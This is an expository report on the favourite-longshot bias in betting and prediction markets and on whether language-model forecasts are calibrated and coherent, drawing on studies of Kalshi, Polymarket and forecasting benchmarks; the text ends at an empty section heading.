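Positive demand means buying Yes contracts, and negative demand means buying No. Demand is proportional to the gap between belief and price, so traders whose beliefs are 5 points above the price want as many Yes contracts as traders 5 points below it want No contracts. In the example, the price stays at 10 cents, the mean belief. If wealthier traders hold different beliefs, the price is the mean belief weighted by wealth.

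Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that when traders had preferences other than logarithmic utility and their beliefs were spread over 10 percentage points, prices were typically within one percentage point of the mean belief. Traders less cautious than those with logarithmic utility produced the usual longshot bias, and more cautious traders produced the reverse. Manski's traders produced the largest errors. Gjerstad (2004) also found, in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, that both caution and the spread of beliefs affect prices.

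This reply is less reassuring for longshots than for evenly matched contests. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found the largest gaps near 0 and 100 cents, and a one-cent error is a fifth of the price of a 5-cent contract. Their main real example was a contract on George W. Bush's re-election that traded at 55 cents, and most assumptions give nearly the same answer at that price.

Actual traders may not match either assumption about stakes. The median Kalshi trade in Bürgi and colleagues' data was 35 dollars, and they doubt that traders set such amounts by maximising logarithmic utility. If everyone bought the same number of contracts, the price would equal the median belief, which is again 10 cents in the example. The size of the bias therefore depends on how much people stake as well as how much they disagree.

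### Information revealed after betting closes

At racetracks, much of the money arrives in the last seconds before a race, so bettors bet without seeing the final odds. *Noise, Information, and the Favorite-Longshot Bias in Parimutuel Predictions* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2010) uses this to explain the longshot bias. In its model, bettors reason correctly and start with the same view of the race, but each also has some private information. They enjoy betting enough to take part despite the track's cut.

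A simplified example shows how this makes favourites too cheap. Two horses seem equally likely to win, and each of 100 bettors has an independent clue that is right 60% of the time. Each bets a dollar on the horse the clue favours. If 55 back horse A, its share of the pool is 55%. But ten more clues favour A than B, and each extra clue multiplies the odds in A's favour by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. That makes the odds 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, which gives A a 98% chance. Anyone who saw the final pool would want to back A, but betting has closed. *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2008) attributes the bias to bettors' inability to act on what they learn from the final pool.

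With few bettors, the bias can reverse. If two of three bettors back A, its share of the pool is 67%, but its chance of winning is only 60%. Lotteries with a shared jackpot are the extreme case, because no player has any information about the draw. Popular numbers are no more likely to win, but their winners split the prize with more people, so they return less than unpopular numbers. At racetracks, popular choices return more. Explanations based on love of risk or misjudged chances do not predict this contrast as directly.

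One large bettor with private information can also affect a pool, as Rufus Isaacs showed in 1953. Each dollar this bettor adds worsens the odds on all the dollars already staked, so the bettor profits most by stopping before the horse's share of the pool reaches its chance of winning. In an example from Ottaviani and Sørensen's survey, a pool has 50 dollars on each of two horses, one of which has a 75% chance of winning. With no track cut, an informed bettor maximises profit by adding 36.60 dollars to that horse, which raises its share only to 63%.

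The exotic-bet test does not rule out the late-betting explanation either, since Snowberg and Wolfers list it among the theories that resemble misperception. But the explanation depends on pool betting, where the odds can change after a bet is placed. Buyers on Kalshi and Polymarket know what they are paying, so final odds cannot surprise them in the same way. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe note that Polymarket's larger bias in heavily traded contracts is consistent with the prediction that more informed bettors strengthen the bias. This is weak support for the explanation, because Polymarket lacks the mechanism behind that prediction.

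### Bookmakers' protection against insiders

Bookmakers set odds in advance and may face customers who know more than they do. In papers from 1991 and 1992, the economist Hyun Song Shin analysed a bookmaker who has no competitors and some customers who already know the winner. These insiders cost the bookmaker the most, relative to the other money staked, when they back a longshot.

Suppose ordinary customers bet 95 dollars on a favourite with a 95% chance and 5 dollars on a longshot with a 5% chance, and an insider who knows the result bets 2 dollars on the winner. At fair odds, the bookmaker takes in 102 dollars and pays out 140 if the longshot wins, but only about 102 if the favourite does. To break even whichever wins, the bookmaker has to set implied probabilities of 6.9% for the longshot and 95.1% for the favourite. The longshot's implied probability rises by more than a third, while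 the favourite's hardly changes. The bookmaker in Shin's model maximises profit instead of breaking even, but raises the longshot's implied probability for the same reason.

In Shin's model, the bias grows with the share of insiders and disappears without them. If there are too many insiders, the bookmaker stops offering bets. The model cannot explain the bias in American racetrack pools, where no bookmaker sets the odds. Karl Whelan, who co-wrote the Kalshi study, shows that competing bookmakers who dislike risk can produce the bias even without insiders, when their customers disagree.

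Kalshi has no bookmaker, but some of its traders have inside information. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) describes a contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. His stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and fraternity members bought No as the Yes price fell from about 70 cents to 30. Bartlett and O'Hara used 41.6 million trades to compare contracts on individual people and companies with contracts on economic indicators and asset prices. Trades moved prices more in the contracts on people and companies, a sign of more private information. Yet makers, whose posted offers expose them to insiders, earned 1.91 cents per contract in that group and 0.82 cents in the other.

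Makers could absorb losses to insiders because other takers overpaid for Yes in contracts on individual names. The overpayment occurred at all prices, including those near 50 cents, so it resembles a shifted intercept more than a favourite–longshot bias. Makers also compete with one another and cannot set prices as Shin's bookmaker does. The Kalshi evidence therefore shows substantial informed trading but does not support Shin's explanation of the price pattern.

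### Fees, tied-up capital and limits on selling

Fees can make longshots a worse bet even when their prices are accurate. In *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, Whelan (2023) starts with a market in which prices equal true probabilities and adds a one-cent fee on each side. If the price of a 5% event stays at 5 cents, a Yes buyer pays 6 cents and loses 17% on average, while a No buyer pays 96 cents and loses about 1%. In Whelan's full calculation, longshot prices fall slightly below true probabilities, but not enough to offset the fee.

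This explanation implies a bias in returns after fees, but no overpricing before fees. Kalshi's data contradict it, because the bias appears before fees and makers lost money on cheap contracts when they paid no fees. Whelan also calculated that Kalshi's fee formula would cause losses of less than 4% at any price, far below the actual losses on longshots. On Polymarket, longshots lost money in markets with no reported fee, and losses were not consistently larger in markets with fees.

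Delayed payment can keep longshots overpriced. Suppose an event has a 3% chance, the contract settles in a year and traders require a 5% annual return. A No contract will pay 97 cents on average, so it is worth 92.4 cents today. Selling Yes, which amounts to buying No, is worthwhile only if Yes costs at least 7.6 cents. Yes could therefore stay at 7 cents, more than twice what the probability implies. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen proposed an explanation of this kind for the bias on the InTrade exchange, where it appeared only in contracts far from settlement. This explanation cannot account for the bias on Kalshi, which was about as strong on the closing day as ten days earlier.

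Limits on betting against longshots help explain why the bias persists, but not why it begins. A racetrack bettor cannot bet directly against a horse, and even bets on underpriced favourites lose money after the track's cut. William Hurley and Lawrence McDonough argued in 1995 that these restrictions stop informed bettors from correcting the odds. Prediction markets let traders bet against a longshot by buying No, but a No contract costs much more than a Yes contract.

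Polymarket offers a partial test of whether a lack of cash keeps longshots overpriced. In a three-candidate election, creating Yes and No contracts for every candidate normally takes three dollars. Where Polymarket allows shared collateral, one dollar can support a set of three Yes contracts, because only one of them can pay. If a lack of cash were keeping longshots overpriced, losses on them should be smaller in events with shared collateral. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found larger losses in these events. When contracts had equal weight, losses were 7.80% with shared collateral and 5.94% without it. When purchases were pooled, they were 25.76% and 9.79%. The comparison involves different events, so it does not show that shared collateral increases the bias.

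Bürgi and colleagues suggest that correcting the bias on Kalshi may not have been worth the effort. The median contract attracted only $8,982 in total. Makers' returns on contracts at 50 cents or more had a standard deviation of 33%, many times their small average gain. Traders could reduce this risk by buying many unrelated contracts, but small markets limit how much money they could invest this way. Traders may also not have known about the bias before researchers documented it.

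### The maker–taker model for Kalshi

Bürgi and colleagues built a model to explain why takers do worse than makers and why both lose on cheap contracts. In the model, traders disagree about how likely an event is and choose between accepting an offer and posting one. Accepting guarantees a trade, while posting gets a better price but may not lead to a trade.

Suppose a trader can buy Yes immediately at 12 cents or post an offer to buy at 9 cents, which has a 60% chance of being accepted. Ignoring fees, a trader who believes the chance of Yes is 14% expects to gain 2 cents by buying now and 0.6 × 5 = 3 cents by posting. A trader who believes it is 20% expects to gain 8 cents by buying now and 6.6 cents by posting. Buying now is the better choice only for traders who believe the chance is above 16.5%. The traders who buy immediately, called takers, are therefore those with the most extreme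 beliefs, and they tend to overpay.

Disagreement and fees alone do not fit the data. If traders are right on average, makers in the model always profit from takers' mistakes, and they profit most on cheap contracts. On Kalshi, makers lost money on those contracts. Bürgi and colleagues therefore let the average belief move from the true probability p towards 50%:

average belief = p + β(0.5 − p).

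The versions that fitted best had β between 0.06 and 0.12. At the chosen value of 0.09, traders on average estimated the probability of a 5% event at about 9%.

Bürgi and colleagues call this bias modest, but in the model the average trader puts a 1% event at 5.4%. The model also crudely gives beliefs the same spread at every probability, so for a 5% event about a fifth of traders assign it a probability below zero. Bürgi and colleagues argue that this has little effect, because these traders act like others with extreme but possible beliefs. However, most Kalshi prices are near the extremes, so the assumption applies to much of the data.

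The model also has more unknowns than equations, so Bürgi and colleagues had to assume a value for the chance that an offer is matched. Different combinations of this chance and the amount of disagreement fit about equally well. They chose the settings to match the returns the model is meant to explain, so the fit is not an independent test. It does show that a small shared misjudgment combined with disagreement could produce Kalshi's prices.

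Makers could also lose because traders sell to them after bad news has made their posted price too high. If so, prices should fall soon after makers buy. On Polymarket, prices rose, even within five minutes, although Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe note that this does not rule out some purchases at outdated prices.

### Sorting the causes

These explanations place the cause in one person's judgment, in preferences over money, or in trade among many people. Some combine them, as the Kalshi model combines misjudgment with disagreement. Polymarket's trading records bear on them unequally:

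| Where the cause lies | Explanation | Evidence from Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| One person's judgment | Overrating small chances | Mixed |
| Preferences over money | Love of risk or rare large wins | Against a distinct group of losing longshot buyers |
| Preferences over money | Reluctance to wait for payment | Not tested directly |
| Trade among many people | Disagreement | Compatible, but not tested |
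| Trade among many people | Late bets in a pool, or a bookmaker's protection | Does not apply directly |
| Trade among many people | Better-informed sellers | Not observed |
| Trade among many people | Fees or the cash needed to sell | Weakened |
| Trade among many people | Takers paying more than makers | Cannot explain all the losses |

Probability weighting is an error of judgment if people believe the distorted chance, and a preference if they know the true chance but give it extra weight. We cannot tell from prices which of the two is happening.

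Polymarket's prices were mostly too high below 50 cents and too low above it, which is consistent with misjudgment. But with contracts weighted equally, the largest errors were in the middle of the range. Prices just above 35 cents were 5.9 percentage points too high, and those just above 60 cents were 7.3 points too low. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe argue that misperception should instead have its strongest effect at the extremes. This is a good objection to the Kalshi model, whose linear pull towards 50% is greatest there, but a weaker objection to compression in log odds, which also produces small percentage-point errors at the extremes. The lack of a clear bias in sports is harder to reconcile with a general flaw in human judgment.

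Evidence on love of risk comes from tracking accounts over time. Of the accounts in the top tenth for longshot buying, 30.4% were in the top tenth again six months later, three times the share expected by chance. A taste for longshots seems to persist. But these accounts did about as well on longshots as other buyers, and their 22.6% share of the gross losses was smaller than their share of the purchases. This weakens the idea that a distinct group of gamblers sustains the bias. It does not rule out a mild taste for longshots among buyers generally, because two people who pay the same price for the same contract get the same return whatever their motives.

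Inexperience does not explain the losses either, since even the most experienced fifth of accounts lost 21.55% on longshots. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe suggest that each contract's price may instead depend on the traders most optimistic about it. The buyers who overpay would then change from contract to contract, and regular longshot buyers would do no worse than anyone else. Testing this would require data on traders' beliefs, which transaction records do not contain.

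## Whether language models overrate unlikely events

A language model overrates unlikely events if, for example, those it gives a 5% chance happen only 2% of the time. Bettors make a similar error when they pay 5 cents for a contract worth 2. The favourite–longshot shape, which compression produces, also requires the model to underrate likely events, so that those it gives a 95% chance happen more than 95% of the time. Applying the log-odds calibration line to three possible faults shows why a test has to cover both ends.

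| Fault | Events given 5% happen | Events given 95% happen |
|---|---|---|
| Compression (slope 1.34) | 1.9% | 98.1% |
| Overconfidence (slope 0.75) | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| A lean towards Yes (intercept −0.75) | 2.4% | 90.0% |

At 5%, compression looks almost the same as a lean towards Yes. At 95%, overconfidence does.

### Hedging in the AIA Forecaster

Alur and colleagues make the most direct claim of compression, writing that language models "hedge too much and are too cautious". They illustrate this with an event that has a true probability of about 0.85 but to which a model assigns 0.6. These numbers are not measurements, and the example raises a difficulty because the right probability depends on what the forecaster knows.

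Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to each of 100 events. A calibrated forecaster with better sources gives 85% to half of them and 35% to the other half. About 60 of the events should then happen, so the model is calibrated too, even though each of its forecasts is 25 points away from the better one. A forecaster with little information should be this cautious. If 75 or 85 of the events happened instead, the model's forecasts would be compressed toward 50%. A single forecast isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

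Alur and colleagues also print two extracts from the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In one, the question was whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month. o3's reasoning included the index's record of rising in roughly 61% of months. Its estimate started at 62% and ended at 60%, almost identical to that base rate. The index rose, but one rise cannot show that 60% was too low.

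The other extract is closer to a longshot error. The question was whether César Cielo would still hold the world record for the 50-metre freestyle a month later. o3 used the record's 14-year survival to estimate a weekly chance of about 0.13% that someone would break it, or roughly 0.6% over the month. It then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to cover unknowns, leaving 3% for the loss of the record. Some allowance was reasonable because the Paris Olympics fell within that month. But *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) puts the base rate for ForecastBench questions of this kind at 99% in favour of the record holder. If 1% was the right figure, someone who paid 3 cents for a $1 contract on a new record would lose two-thirds of the stake on average.

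Two extracts are too few to establish a pattern, but ForecastBench scores give a more general measure. Alur and colleagues got the system's best Brier score by multiplying its log odds by 2.27, which suggests that its forecasts were strongly compressed toward 50%. The best multiplier for the superforecasters' median forecasts was 1.72, so these also looked compressed on these questions. Averaging may explain part of both results. The system combines ten runs, each with its own searches, and the superforecasters' forecast is the median of about eight people. When forecasters each have information that the others lack, their average tends to be too moderate even if each of them is calibrated.

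The multiplier is also weak evidence about forecasts of 5%. Multiplying log odds by 2.27 turns 30% into 13% and 5% into 0.1%. If the corrected figures are right, fixing the 30% forecast improves the expected Brier score by 0.030, more than 12 times as much as fixing the 5% forecast. A multiplier chosen to minimise the Brier score therefore mostly reflects errors in the middle of the range. With a slightly milder correction, Alur and colleagues found the largest gains for forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%.

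### Model forecasts beside Kalshi prices

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compares models directly with the betting market Kalshi. Its test platform, Prophet Arena, collects open questions from Kalshi every day and has models forecast them before the outcomes are known. One search model gathers the news, and every forecasting model receives the same articles and current Kalshi prices, so differences between the forecasts come from how the models use information, not how well they search. The comparison leaves out forecasts made in the last three hours, when access to live news matters most.

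The dataset contains 72,136 contracts on 1,367 events that settled before 11 October 2025. About three-quarters of the events are in sports. To measure calibration, each model's forecasts are sorted into probability bands. The calibration error is the average gap between the mean forecast and the actual frequency in each band, with more weight on bands that contain more forecasts.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Brier score | Returned per dollar bet |
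|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.1 points | 0.194 | $0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 4.2 points | 0.184 | $0.94 |
| Grok 4 | 4.3 points | 0.189 | $0.86 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.0 points | 0.219 | $0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7 points | 0.197 | $0.88 |
| Kalshi prices | 6.9 points | 0.187 | $0.90 |

The calibration error ignores whether a gap is positive or negative, so a model whose forecasts are too moderate can have the same error as one whose forecasts are too extreme. The evidence on direction comes from a smaller comparison of 100 of the events. Most models gave probabilities close to the prices in their prompts but somewhat more moderate. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a probability near 100%, even when the price was that high. GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed prices more closely, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes went slightly above them at around 50–60%. Yang and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as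 systematic conservatism.

However, this comparison includes only contracts that resolved Yes, and on those contracts any forecaster less informed than the market looks too moderate. Suppose a market prices 50 contracts at 90 cents and 50 at 10 cents, and these prices are exactly right, so 45 of the first group and 5 of the second resolve Yes. Another forecaster cannot tell the groups apart and gives every contract 50%, which is also calibrated because half of all the contracts resolve Yes. Among the 50 that did, the average price was 82 cents and the average forecast was 50%, a 32-point gap that looks like hedging even though the forecaster made no calibration error.

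The same thing happens with any set of calibrated forecasts. An event given probability f happens with probability f, so high forecasts are overrepresented among the events that happen. The average forecast for those events is

μ + V/μ,

where μ is the average forecast for all events and V is the variance of the forecasts. A forecaster with less information cannot separate likely events from unlikely ones as well, so V is smaller and the average among the winners is lower. In the example, V is 0.16 for the market and zero for the other forecaster.

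The models in Prophet Arena had the prices and could have copied them. If the prices were calibrated, moving all of them towards 50% would be a real error. But a model that gives too much weight to older news articles behaves much like a less informed forecaster, and Yang and colleagues found that prices reflected late news sooner than the models' forecasts did. The scale's upper limit also has an effect, because winning contracts tend to have high prices, and a forecast that differs from a price of 98 cents has much more room to be lower than higher. To separate these explanations, researchers would also need to include the losing contracts and check how often events happened at each combination of price and forecast.

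The betting results weakly hint at compression, the shading of probabilities towards 50%. Yang and colleagues simulated a one-dollar bet on every contract, buying Yes if the model's probability was at least as high as the price and No otherwise. A model that shades every price towards 50% would always buy the cheaper side, so it would bet only on longshots. If Yes costs 5 cents and the model's probability is 8%, the rule buys Yes. If Yes costs 95 cents and the model's probability is 92%, the rule buys No for 5 cents. All five models lost money, and Llama 4 Scout, which shaded prices heavily, lost the most. But it also had the worst Brier score, and poor forecasts lose money with or without compression.

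### Direct questions and invented stories

In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) found mostly overconfidence. Lu tested 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. In the direct prompt, Lu told the model it was a superforecaster, supplied news summaries, and asked for arguments in both directions, a range and then a probability. Lu collected five answers to each question.

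With this prompt, models typically overestimated the probability of likely events. GPT-4.1 was close to perfect calibration up to about 70%, but events to which it gave higher probabilities happened much less often than it predicted. Qwen3-32B gave probabilities near 100% to events that happened about half the time. o3 and o3-pro were better calibrated. Lu describes the models as decently calibrated below 10%.

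The models overrated likely events and were about right on unlikely ones, which is not the favourite–longshot pattern. This doesn't prove that they handled unlikely events well, because overconfidence and a lean towards Yes can offset each other for unlikely events, while they add up for likely ones. A forecaster with both errors from the first table would give 5% to events that happen 4.9% of the time, and 95% to events that happen only 81% of the time.

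Lu also tried a narrative prompt with the same news, asking the model to write a scene, set on the day the question resolved, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the outcome. With this prompt, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. Lu calls this extreme underconfidence, but it differs from compression in the sense used here, because compression alone would leave forecasts of 50% correct, and these were too low.

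The narrative prompt also reduced accuracy. The Brier score rose from 0.135 to 0.199 for o3 and from 0.181 to 0.235 for the newer Claude version. A finding that a model hedges or is overconfident therefore applies only to the prompt used. The calibration of o3 also appeared to differ between tests. It was among the better calibrated models with Lu's direct prompt, but forecasts from the system that Alur and colleagues built on it looked compressed. The two tests used different questions, searches and ways of combining answers, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

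### Differences between sources of questions

Murphy built an agent that searches the web and, after each step, updates a probability and a written summary of the evidence. He tested it on 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025, mainly with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. While fitting corrections for individual question sources, he noticed that the forecasts tended to be overconfident for Polymarket questions and underconfident for questions from DBnomics, an economic database. He does not report how large these errors were.

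The DBnomics result may not concern a language model. The questions were about whether the temperature at a French weather station would be higher on a later date. The main version of the system answered them with a simple statistical method, counting how often past temperatures at that time of year had exceeded the threshold. The Polymarket result does concern a language model, but its prompt included the market price. Across all sources, Murphy found no statistically clear improvement from recalibrating Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts, which is some evidence against strong compression in that system.

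Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models only the text of 3,000 settled Polymarket questions, without searches or market prices. On the roughly 1,500 questions that settled on or after 30 June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. A forecaster who always gave the overall share of Yes outcomes as the probability would have scored a worse 0.216. The older Qwen2.5 32B was not significantly better than this constant forecast, and the 7B version was worse.

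Li and colleagues also split the Brier score for Claude Opus into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty
0.193 = 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, so lower is better. The square root of Opus's reliability is 0.11, a typical gap of 11 percentage points (95% interval about 8 to 14). Opus was therefore noticeably miscalibrated, but because the gaps are squared, reliability doesn't show whether its probabilities were too high or too low.

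Resolution measures how far the event frequencies in different groups of forecasts are from the overall frequency. It indicates how widely a calibrated forecaster's predictions would vary if they could tell the questions apart equally well. The uncertainty term implies that about 31% of the questions resolved Yes, assuming that No was the more common outcome. A calibrated forecaster with a resolution of 0.034 would give forecasts that average about 31%, with a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, so very low forecasts would be rare. Li and colleagues describe the Claude models as converging on the same hedged predictions, and much of that hedging may be appropriate for a model given only the question.

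The same paper cites a 2025 study by Lukas Nel, which found that leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 Kalshi questions and mostly did worse than predicting the base rate. Models can therefore be overconfident even when they lack information.

### Base rates

Most questions on forecasting platforms resolve No, and this can make an ordinary bias look like a longshot bias. Of the 200 questions that Murphy took from prediction markets and similar platforms, 25 resolved Yes, or one in eight. Consider a forecaster who weighs the evidence about each question correctly but starts from even odds instead of one in eight. Correcting the starting point divides the odds of every forecast by seven:

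| Stated probability | Actual frequency |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 3.4% |
| 80% | 36% |

This fault is a bias towards Yes, since the forecaster overrates likely events as well as unlikely ones. Telling it apart from compression requires well-founded forecasts above 80%, but a test with so few Yes outcomes may contain hardly any.

The share of Yes outcomes also depends on how people write questions. Asking whether a government will survive the year instead of whether it will fall turns a longshot into a favourite. Bürgi and colleagues avoided this problem on Kalshi by counting both sides of each trade. An equivalent test for models would combine the events a model gives 5% with the opposites of the events it gives 95%. Researchers should also report the two groups separately, because combining them would hide a bias towards Yes.

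### Outcomes that leak into the test

Researchers often test models on questions that have already been settled, which is quick but requires hiding the outcomes from the models. Alur and colleagues asked a search service about the share price of the fashion company Tapestry, with a cutoff date of July 2024. The answer included the price in July 2025 because a web page showed a live price. They estimate 1.65% of their search results revealed later information. Removing every suspicious response changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161.

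Leakage was much worse with OpenAI's OSS-120b. The model appeared to beat the market, with a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.111 for prices, until Alur and colleagues found that 17% of its news searches revealed information about the outcome. These searches affected 57% of the questions. In Murphy's audit, filters removed 320 of 341 search results that a second model identified as leaks, but 14 of the 76 questions that involved web searches still had at least one suspicious result.

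A model can also learn outcomes in training. Li and colleagues used the same cutoff date for all their Claude models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data ran to January 2026. About 480 of the 1,152 questions they classed as later than its training had settled before its training data ended. Its Brier score of 0.189 was no better than the other Claude models' scores, so it probably gained little from remembered outcomes.

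Leakage can make a model's forecasts look compressed as well as inflate their accuracy. Suppose a calibrated model gives 10% to 100 events, and 10 of them happen. It also gives 10% to another 25 events whose outcomes have leaked, because it does not fully rely on the reports that they did not happen. Only 10 of the 125 events, or 8%, then happen. The model seems to overrate unlikely events in general, although its forecasts without leaked outcomes are calibrated. Prophet Arena avoids this problem by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist.

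### How thinly the studies measure the tail

Testing whether events given a 5% chance happen 5% of the time takes a lot of data. If a model gives 5% to 100 independent events, about five should happen. If its error is as large as in the Kalshi example, where 5-cent contracts win 3% of the time, about three would happen. Chance alone often changes the count by two, so 100 forecasts are too few to distinguish the two cases. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires around 800 forecasts. Detecting the gap between Polymarket's average longshot price of 1.2 cents and its win rate of 0.96% would take about 16,000.

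Most of the tests described here have a few hundred to about 1,500 suitable questions, and only some of those receive forecasts near 5%. Prophet Arena has 72,136 contracts, but they come from 1,367 events, an average of 53 per event. Contracts on the same event are not independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated questions would. For example, a model that underrates the eventual champion probably overrates many of the other teams.

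Some systems also cannot give very small probabilities. Murphy's agent limits each run's forecast to between 2% and 98%, whatever the model concludes. Twenty of the questions were about whether a vaccine for a certain disease would exist within one to three months, and all of them resolved No. The 2% floor may be far above the right probability for such events, even if the model judged them well.

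Most of the reported results for forecasts below 10% are descriptions without precise frequencies. Lu found decent calibration in this range. Yang and colleagues report that o3, the best calibrated of their 23 models, was almost always right when it gave less than 10% or more than 90%. That would be good calibration if its forecasts below 10% averaged 1%, but substantial overrating if they averaged 7%. The figures from Li and colleagues and the multipliers from Alur and colleagues average over forecasts of all sizes, not just those below 10%.

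The evidence therefore suggests that some forecasting systems compress their probabilities, mainly in the middle of the range, and that others are overconfident. It does not show that language models in general overrate unlikely events as betting markets do. The models tested date from 2024 to early 2026, so even a clear result might not hold for later models.

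## When the probabilities of all outcomes do not add up

Testing a model's calibration near 5% takes hundreds of settled questions. Testing its coherence takes none, so researchers can check forecasts about 2030 today.

### Four rules and a Dutch book

Most tests of coherence use four rules:

| Rule | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | China blockades Taiwan by a certain date, or does not | The two probabilities add up to 100% |
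| Partitions | Each team in a league wins this year's championship | All the probabilities add up to 100% |
| Narrower and wider events | A candidate wins by at least 5% of the vote, or by at least 1% | The narrower event is never the likelier one |
| Equivalent descriptions | A conflict causes at least 1,000 deaths, or its death toll reaches four figures | The two probabilities are equal |

The example of the winning margin comes from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026). Breaking any of the rules exposes a forecaster to a Dutch book, a set of bets against the forecaster's probabilities that wins whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no such bets exist. One can therefore check coherence by searching for these bets, as Andrews and Sarkar (2026) do in *Dutch Books for Language Models*.

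Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, about the war in Ukraine. In one chat, it gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass region at the end of October 2026. In another, it gave an 80% chance that Russia would control at least 75%. Controlling at least 75% of the region implies controlling at least 70%, so the second outcome cannot be more likely than the first.

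Suppose someone accepts both figures as fair prices for contracts that pay one dollar. A trader buys the 70% contract from this person for 60 cents and sells them the 75% contract for 80 cents. The trader starts with 20 cents in hand and keeps at least that much in every case:

| Share of the Donbass under Russian control | Trader receives | Trader pays out | Trader's final profit |
|---|---|---|---|
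| Below 70% | $0 | $0 | $0.20 |
| From 70% to just under 75% | $1 | $0 | $1.20 |
| 75% or more | $1 | $1 | $0.20 |

### Arbitrage on exchanges

Arbitrage is profiting from conflicting prices without taking a risk. On an exchange, arbitrage also reduces the conflict. Suppose the Yes contracts on three candidates cost 50, 35 and 20 cents, a total of 105. The No contracts then cost 50, 65 and 80 cents, or $1.95 for all three. Exactly two of them will pay $1 each, so buying all three earns 5 cents whoever wins. Each purchase of No pushes down the price of Yes, which brings the total closer to 100. If the Yes prices total 95 cents instead, traders can buy all three Yes contracts and collect a dollar.

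Fees and the wait for settlement limit how closely arbitrage can hold the total to 100. With a fee of one cent per contract, buying the three No contracts earns 2 cents instead of 5, and at a total of 103 it earns nothing. The wait can cost more than the fees. A trader who requires a 5% annual return and has to tie up $1.95 for a year needs a profit of nearly 10 cents. Traders may also be unable to sell the set for 105 cents even when the most recent trades add up to that, because the best offers from current buyers may add up to only 99. Yang and colleagues found that even the Yes and No prices of a single Kalshi contract may not sum exactly to a dollar. They attribute this to fees and rescale the prices before using them as forecasts.

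Polymarket's shared collateral removes most of the cost of waiting. A trader can deposit $1 to create the three Yes contracts and immediately sell the set for $1.05, making a 5-cent profit.

Arbitrage corrects the total of the prices, but it does not correct a favourite–longshot bias. In an election where the favourite has an 80% chance and each of four other candidates has 5%, the favourite might cost 72 cents and each of the others 7 cents. Buyers of the longshots then lose 29% on average and buyers of the favourite gain 11%, but no set of bets guarantees a profit because the prices total exactly 100 cents. A trader exploiting the bias has to accept the risk that a longshot wins.

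### The bookmaker's 105%

The probabilities implied by a bookmaker's odds can add up to more than 100%. This excess, called the overround, does not imply that the bookmaker is mistaken about the chances, because the odds are selling prices. A bookmaker whose odds on a tennis match imply 80% and 25% may believe that the chances are 77% and 23% and have added the extra 5 percentage points as a margin.

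A total below 100% would cost a bookmaker money, because customers could back both players and be certain to profit. The total can also fall below 100% when customers combine odds from different bookmakers, even if each bookmaker keeps a margin. If one offers 1.30 on the favourite and another offers 4.60 on the longshot, the implied probabilities are 76.9% and 21.7%. Someone who stakes $76.92 with the first and $21.74 with the second pays $98.66 and collects $100 whoever wins. The threat of such bets limits how much bookmakers' odds can differ.

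Unlike a bookmaker, a language model charges no margin, so if its win probabilities for the two players total 105%, at least one of them is wrong.

### Measuring an inconsistency by the profit it allows

In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr showed that GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers to simple pairs of questions, such as whether an event would happen and whether it would not. They scored each kind of inconsistency on its own scale, mostly by the gap in percentage points. Paleka and colleagues later replaced these scales with a single measure, the profit an arbitrageur could guarantee.

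At fixed prices, the arbitrageur can repeat the bets indefinitely, so this profit has no limit. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market maker that changes its price as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p earns ln(p) − ln(p₀) if the event happens and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − p₀) if it does not.

Suppose a forecaster gives probability a to an event and b to its negation. The arbitrageur moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, which are coherent. The combined profit on both markets is

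2 ln(p) − ln(a(1 − b)) if the event happens, and
2 ln(1 − p) − ln((1 − a)b) if it does not.

Raising p increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest where the two are equal. This happens when

p/(1 − p) = √(a(1 − b)) / √((1 − a)b).

Substituting this value of p into either line gives the measure:

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

If b = 1 − a, the sum inside the logarithm is 1 and V is zero. For answers of 50% and 60%, V is about 0.01, the threshold at which Paleka and colleagues count a violation. The arbitrageur then moves the prices to 45% and 55%.

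V is larger for the same gap when the probabilities are near 0% or 100%. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by 10 points, but V is 0.057, more than five times as large. The first answer implies an 11% chance that the event will not happen, and the second implies a 1% chance. For anyone buying longshots, this is a much larger disagreement than one between 40% and 50%.

### Consistency and accuracy

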